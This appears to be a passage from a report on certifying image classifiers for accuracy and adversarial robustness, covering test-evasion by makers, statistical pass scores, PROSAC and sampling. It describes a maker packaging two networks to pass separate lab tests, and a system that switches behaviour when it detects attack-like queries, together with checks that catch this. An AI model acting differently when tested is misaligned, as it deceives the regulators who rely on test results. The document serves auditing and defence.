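Suppose a rule requires 90% clean and 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the earlier experiment with different training budgets, the standard network had 95.37% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and the network trained at 8/255 had 86.40% clean and 45.09% robust accuracy. Neither meets both requirements, nor do the three networks trained at smaller budgets.

A maker could put both networks in one package with a setting that selects between them. It would send the package to one laboratory for the accuracy test with the standard network switched on, and to another laboratory for the attack test with the robust network switched on. Both reports would show a pass for the same product and version number.

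Several checks together would prevent this:

- Before any test, the laboratory computes a cryptographic hash of the weights, code and settings. This is a short code that changes if anything in the files changes. Each test report must include the same hash.
- The attack test starts by labelling the unaltered pictures. If both laboratories use the same pictures, a system without randomness should give every picture the same label in both tests. Here, the second laboratory would find 86.40% clean accuracy where the first had found 95.37%.
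- The laboratory saves the attacked pictures, mixes them with unaltered ones in random order and runs them all again. This can expose a system that switches to its robust network when it notices a long series of similar queries.
- After the product goes on sale, the authority buys a copy and compares its hash with the one in the reports.

Comparing labels adds the least work of any check, because an attack test has to record them anyway. It also works when the maker has changed something outside the files, such as a server setting. For a randomised system, the laboratory would have to fix the source of randomness or compare accuracies instead of labels.

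### Testing again after changes

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessing a system at planned intervals and after important changes, including retraining, changes in how people use it, and newly discovered attacks. One respondent warned against a full assessment after every minor change. A rule could exempt changes, such as a new menu, that don't affect the weights, input processing or decision settings.

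After any other change, the laboratory should repeat both tests, even if the maker meant to improve only one of the two accuracies. Retraining on new pictures might raise clean accuracy but lower robustness without anyone noticing.

Replaying the attacked pictures saved from the last audit is a quick way to test a new version of the network, but it isn't enough, because those pictures exploit the old network's weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks carried over from one network to another typically succeed less than half the time. If the new version mislabels too many of these pictures, it has failed, but if it labels them correctly, the laboratory still has to test it with new attacks.

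If a new attack brings an unchanged product below its minimum, the authority must either withdraw the certificate at once or give the maker time to repair the product. Immediate withdrawal makes sense if attackers can already use the attack and errors are dangerous. In other cases a repair deadline may be better, since a hurried update could lower clean accuracy for every user.

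## Statistical pass-or-fail tests

Suppose a laboratory has chosen its attacks and tests a system on 1,000 inputs. The system labels 905 correctly without alteration and 610 under attack. Both scores are above the model clause's minimums of 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy. But the clause applies to all the inputs the system will receive in use, and on another 1,000 of them it might have labeled only 893 and 598 correctly. To be 95% confident that the system meets the minimums, the laboratory has to require higher test scores.

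### Passing scores

If the laboratory draws n inputs independently and at random, and the system's true accuracy is p, the number of correct labels X follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(X\ge c)=\sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The laboratory should set each passing score at the lowest score that a system exactly at the required minimum reaches at most 5% of the time. Out of 1,000, that score is 916 for the 90% minimum and 626 for the 60% minimum. Less accurate systems reach these scores even less often. Lowering either score by one would raise the chance of a wrong pass to about 6%. With a passing score of 900 for the 90% minimum, a system with a true accuracy of 89% would pass about one time in six, and a system at exactly 90% would pass about half the time.

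Many testers use a bell-curve approximation instead of this exact calculation, but here the usual approximation would wrongly accept 915. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing automated decision policies, uses the exact version (the Clopper–Pearson interval) because the approximation is unreliable for proportions near 0 or 1.

Allowing for chance can change which models pass, even with 10,000 test inputs. Five models on the RobustBench leaderboard had at least 93% clean and 70% robust accuracy. If the CIFAR-10 test pictures were a random sample, a model would need to score about 93.4% and 70.8% to show with 95% confidence that it meets those minimums. Only two of the five reach both scores.

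### Why two tests need no correction

Requiring a classifier to pass both an accuracy test and a robustness test does not call for a stricter limit on each test's chance of passing a bad classifier. Stricter limits are often needed when passing either test is enough, because a bad classifier then has two chances to pass by luck. When it must pass both, adding the second test cannot make approval more likely.

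Suppose a system misses the accuracy minimum. To win approval it must at least pass the accuracy test, which happens no more than 5% of the time. If it misses the robustness minimum instead, the same holds for the attack test. Whichever minimum it misses,

$$P(\text{approval})\le P(\text{passing the test for that minimum})\le 0.05.$$

Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed it for products that must meet several standards, such as upholstery fabric with separate requirements for strength, colour and fire resistance. The tests don't need to be independent, so the laboratory can use the same 1,000 inputs for both. Nor does it need to cut the error limit for each test to 2.5% to keep the overall limit at 5%. Doing so would raise the passing scores to 919 and 631 and reject more good systems.

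Relaxing each test instead would make it easier for a system that misses only one minimum to win approval. If each test allowed a 22% chance of a wrong pass, a system that just missed one minimum and easily met the other would be approved about 22% of the time, even though a system that just missed both would be approved only 5% of the time if the tests were independent. Berger shows that the hardest systems to reject are those that narrowly miss one minimum and easily meet the rest.

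The US drug regulator, the FDA, follows the same reasoning in its 2022 guidance on clinical trials. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. When a drug must succeed on both, the FDA requires no correction but does not let companies relax the individual tests.

Repeated attempts, by contrast, make a wrong pass more likely, because one success is enough. A maker who submitted the same slightly inadequate system ten times, with fresh inputs each time, could have nearly a 40% chance of passing at least once. A rule should therefore limit resubmissions or make the test stricter each time. The same problem arises when a maker enters several versions and sells whichever passes. *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019) addresses this problem for medical prediction models, which must meet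 minimums for two kinds of accuracy. Its method corrects for the number of models but not for the two minimums.

### The risk to the maker

A test can also reject a good system. Berger calls the chance of this the producer's risk, and the chance of approving a bad product the consumer's risk. When a classifier must be both accurate and robust, these are the maker's risk and the regulator's risk, respectively.

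A system with a true clean accuracy of 92% and a true accuracy of 64% under the laboratory's attacks should pass, but with 1,000 inputs it fails the accuracy test about 30% of the time and the attack test about 17%. It fails at least one of them about 38% of the time, compared with about 42% if each test used separate inputs. Using the same inputs helps because an input that the system gets wrong without an attack also counts as an error under attack, so failures on the two tests tend to coincide.

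More inputs lower the maker's risk without raising the regulator's:

| Inputs | Clean passing score | Robust passing score | Fails accuracy test | Fails attack test | Fails at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 916 | 626 | 30% | 17% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 1,823 | 1,237 | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 2,728 | 1,845 | 2% | 0.2% | 2% |

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, give a standard formula for planning the sample size. If the regulator's and maker's risks on one test are both to be 5%, with a minimum p₀ and a true accuracy p₁, it becomes

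$$n\approx\left(1.645\cdot\frac{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

The accuracy test needs about 2,210 inputs and the attack test about 1,590. The accuracy test needs more because the system exceeds the required accuracy by only two points, while it exceeds the required robustness by four. Without more inputs, a better system with 94% clean accuracy and 68% robust accuracy would fail the original 1,000-input test only about once in a thousand tries.

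The laboratory can save work by running the less demanding accuracy test first and skipping the attacks if the system fails. It could also test in two stages. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) describes double sampling, in which a second sample is drawn only if the result on a small first sample is unclear. The laboratory has to set the passing scores for both stages in advance, because adding inputs after every narrow fail would give bad systems extra chances to pass.

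EU product law already contains numerical limits of this kind. Under the Measuring Instruments Directive, which covers devices such as gas and electricity meters, a batch with 7% faulty instruments may have at most a 5% chance of acceptance. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) calculates that the smallest suitable test takes 42 instruments and accepts the batch only if none is faulty. This test protects buyers, but it would also reject a batch with 1% faulty instruments about 34% of the time. The EU AI Act has no equivalent limit. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify at what confidence level, or for how long, a claim of conformity must hold.

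### More inputs don't fix a weak attack

The confidence level accounts only for random variation in which test inputs were sampled. The laboratory can be 95% confident about robust accuracy under the attacks it ran, but a stronger attack may find errors on the same inputs.

One CIFAR-10 classifier in the previous section had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, which AutoAttack lowered to 26.93%. Suppose a laboratory had used the developers' attack on 1,000 fresh inputs and found 669 correct labels. It could have concluded with 95% confidence that accuracy under that attack was above about 64%. Testing 10,000 inputs with the same share correct would have raised this lower bound to about 66%, further from the AutoAttack result, so the laboratory would have needed a better attack rather than a larger sample.

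Certified accuracy errs in the other direction, by underestimating robust accuracy. If the laboratory can prove robustness on 626 of 1,000 random inputs, it can be 95% confident that the system meets the 60% minimum against every change within the budget. But a system with 70% robust accuracy could fail if the method could prove robustness on only 55% of inputs, and testing more inputs wouldn't help.

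Certified scores still need an allowance for chance. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives a simple formula that subtracts about 4.3 points from the certified share at 95% confidence with 1,000 inputs. A system would then need 643 certified inputs to pass. The exact test requires only 626, so a rule should specify the calculation method as well as the confidence level.

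### PROSAC

Even a single attack has settings, such as the number and size of its steps, and an attacker can choose the ones that work best. In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed a pass-or-fail test that accounts for this choice. They define the risk R(λ) as the probability that a system labels an unaltered input correctly but mislabels the version attacked with settings λ. The maximum risk, R*, is the risk at the attacker's best settings.

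The definition of a safe model uses two tolerances: α, the highest acceptable value of R*, and ζ, the regulator's risk, which is the highest acceptable chance of declaring R* to be below α when it is actually above. A model that passes a test with these tolerances is "(α, ζ)-safe".

The tester fixes the attack, the norm, the budget and a finite list of settings, then runs the attack on n random inputs. If it makes the system mislabel a share r of them that were originally correct, the p-value for those settings is

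$$p(\lambda)=\min\left\{e^{-n\,h(r,\alpha)},\ e\cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le\lceil nr\rceil\big)\right\},$$

where Bin(n, α) is a binomial count with success probability α, and h(r, α) = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)). The formula applies when r is below α. A small p-value means that so few successful attacks would be unlikely if the true risk were α or more.

The tester passes the model if the largest p-value over all the settings is at most ζ. This is the intersection–union argument again. The model is unsafe if any setting is too effective, so it must pass the test for every setting, and adding settings requires no correction for multiple testing.

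Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures with α = 10% and ζ = 5%. With these values, the model passes if no settings make it misclassify more than 80 pictures. The exact binomial test would allow 84. The difference comes from the factor e, which makes the formula valid for partial errors as well as right-or-wrong scoring.

Trying every combination of settings can take too long, so the test uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from earlier results which settings are worth trying next. The search might miss the worst settings, so the guarantee requires a somewhat stricter limit than ζ. In a check on a ResNet-18 with 100 combinations, the search gave a higher p-value after enough rounds than trying all 100, which makes a wrong pass less likely.

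### Which networks did better

The experiments compared nine networks under several attacks. Six had ordinary training: three sizes of vision transformer and three of ResNet, an older design that analyses an image by combining information from small neighbouring regions. The other three had adversarial training.

The vision transformers generally had lower p-values than the ResNets, as did the larger networks compared with smaller ones of the same type. With the same number of pictures and the same α, a lower p-value means the attack succeeded on fewer pictures. Feng and colleagues had expected that large networks might be easier to fool because they can fit irrelevant details of their training data. They suggest that transformers do better because they compare distant parts of a picture, but Feng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

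These comparisons don't show that a large transformer is robust enough without a defence. The undefended ImageNet network in the section on mixtures had zero accuracy under AutoAttack. In the PROSAC experiments too, adversarial training generally improved the p-values, but it considerably reduced clean accuracy.

### What a PROSAC pass certifies

A pass applies only to one named attack at one budget, in one norm, with the listed settings. Another attack could make the classifier mislabel far more pictures, so the test can't justify the phrase "provably safe" in the paper's title. Requiring a pass on each of several attacks would help, but it still wouldn't cover attacks nobody has thought of.

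The test also assumes that the attacker uses the same settings for every picture. Suppose one combination of settings breaks 70 of the 1,000 pictures and another breaks a different 70. The model passes because the highest count is 70, but an attacker who tried both combinations on every picture would break 140. AutoAttack avoids this problem by counting a picture as a failure if any of its attacks succeeds.

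PROSAC sets no minimum for clean accuracy, because its risk is the difference between clean and measured robust accuracy. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a risk of zero and passes. At α = 10%, a system with 92% clean and 64% robust accuracy would fail because its risk is 28%, but one with 65% and 60% would pass with a risk of 5%. To test the model clause's robustness minimum, the laboratory should count every wrong label under attack, set α to 40%, and test clean accuracy separately.

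PROSAC limits the regulator's risk but not the maker's risk of having a safe model rejected. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it acceptable as a first step.

### Later proposals

Several later methods replace the attacker with random changes. Mu and Lim estimate the probability that a system gives the correct label after a random change to a random input. They argue that robust accuracy is too strict and that the bounds from attacks and proofs are usually too far apart to be informative.

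*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based on random changes. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of changes. A laboratory then samples changes from that range and estimates how often they cause an error. This separates the political decision from the measurement, and the laboratory doesn't need access to the system's weights.

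But random changes are much weaker than ones an attacker chooses. In the panda example, changes in the worst directions shifted a linear model's sum by about 1,054 times the average weight. If the directions are random and the weights are similar in size, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is only about 2.7 times the average weight. A system could therefore pass a random test even if it has no robust accuracy. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks, so their certificate might support a claim about accidental errors under Article 15(4) of the AI Act, but not one about adversarial examples under Article 15(5).

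Very low failure limits are also impractical to test this way. Levy and Perl give the example of an emergency braking system with a limit of one in a billion. With Hoeffding's inequality, which they propose for bounding the error, reaching 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs even if the system never failed.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still assumes a deliberate attacker. It uses a reliable proof method on a sample of unaltered inputs to calibrate a check that needs less computation, and limits how often that check wrongly approves an input. The limit holds for any change within the budget, so this method comes closer to the model clause than PROSAC does. However, the limit is an average over inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular approval is correct.

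*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies statistical tests to language models that screen for malicious requests. Its certificate bounds the share of attacks the filter misses, but doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the filter. The equivalent of requiring both accuracy and robustness would be to bound missed attacks and wrongly blocked innocent requests together, which remains an open problem in this setting.

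### Sampling from real use

All these tests need inputs that represent the system's actual use. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that such testing should be the core of AI certification. They wrote about the draft AI Act, which they criticised for demanding large amounts of documentation without testable quality requirements. They want three things:

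1. A definition of the application precise enough to draw random samples from it.
2. Minimum performance requirements based on the risks of that application.
3. A statistical test of those requirements on independent random samples.

They argue that nobody can predict from a neural network's design or training data how well it will work on new inputs, so developers have to measure this, much as drug companies measure whether a drug works. They reject fixed test sets for certification because information about the test inputs would eventually reach developers and influence training. Instead, they want the laboratory to draw new inputs after training. They also oppose rules that training data must be representative, since even balanced training data doesn't guarantee a fair or accurate system.

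One of the three worked for TÜV Austria, a certification company that would presumably benefit from mandatory testing. The company has developed a catalogue of requirements for certifying AI, but *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that it isn't public, so outside auditors can't use it directly.

The adopted Act imposes duties on the quality and relevance of test data, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe, but it still sets no minimums. In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, Alves and Kalinowski (2026) tried a similar approach on two AI systems in industry, using numerical limits, random sampling within subgroups and confidence intervals. They concluded that the approach was feasible, but they tested the systems' correctness, not their resistance to attacks.

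A maker seldom knows the distribution of future inputs well enough to sample from it. Suppose a melanoma app is right on 95% of photographs taken in clinics and 80% of those taken at home. If 80% of the test sample comes from clinics, the expected accuracy is 92%. But if half of the photographs in real use are taken at home, it is 87.5%, below the 90% minimum. The confidence interval does not account for this difference, because it is valid only if the sample has the same mix as real use.

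Nessler and colleagues concede that nobody can write down a complete probability distribution for a realistic application. They propose describing in words how to collect one random input at a time, including details such as the camera, the patient's position and the region. That would at least let an independent laboratory repeat the sampling, but it doesn't help much with a new product that has no users yet. They also accept that differences between the tested and actual inputs remain an unsolved problem for certification.

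A regulator can make the result depend less on the mix by setting the same minimums for each important group. An app that reaches 90% on both clinic and home photographs reaches 90% for any mix of the two. The intersection–union argument still applies, so the extra tests need no correction. However, each group needs its own sample, and the maker's risk rises again. Group minimums can't protect against a kind of photograph that nobody included.

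A random sample doesn't represent deliberate attacks either, since attacked inputs usually fall outside the application's normal distribution. Nessler and colleagues therefore treat attacks as a separate problem. The laboratory can still draw the original inputs at random and then attack each one, as in the example with 1,000 inputs. Users and their cameras also change over time, so even a sound result goes out of date, and *Conformance as a Distribution* proposes giving each claim an expiry date.
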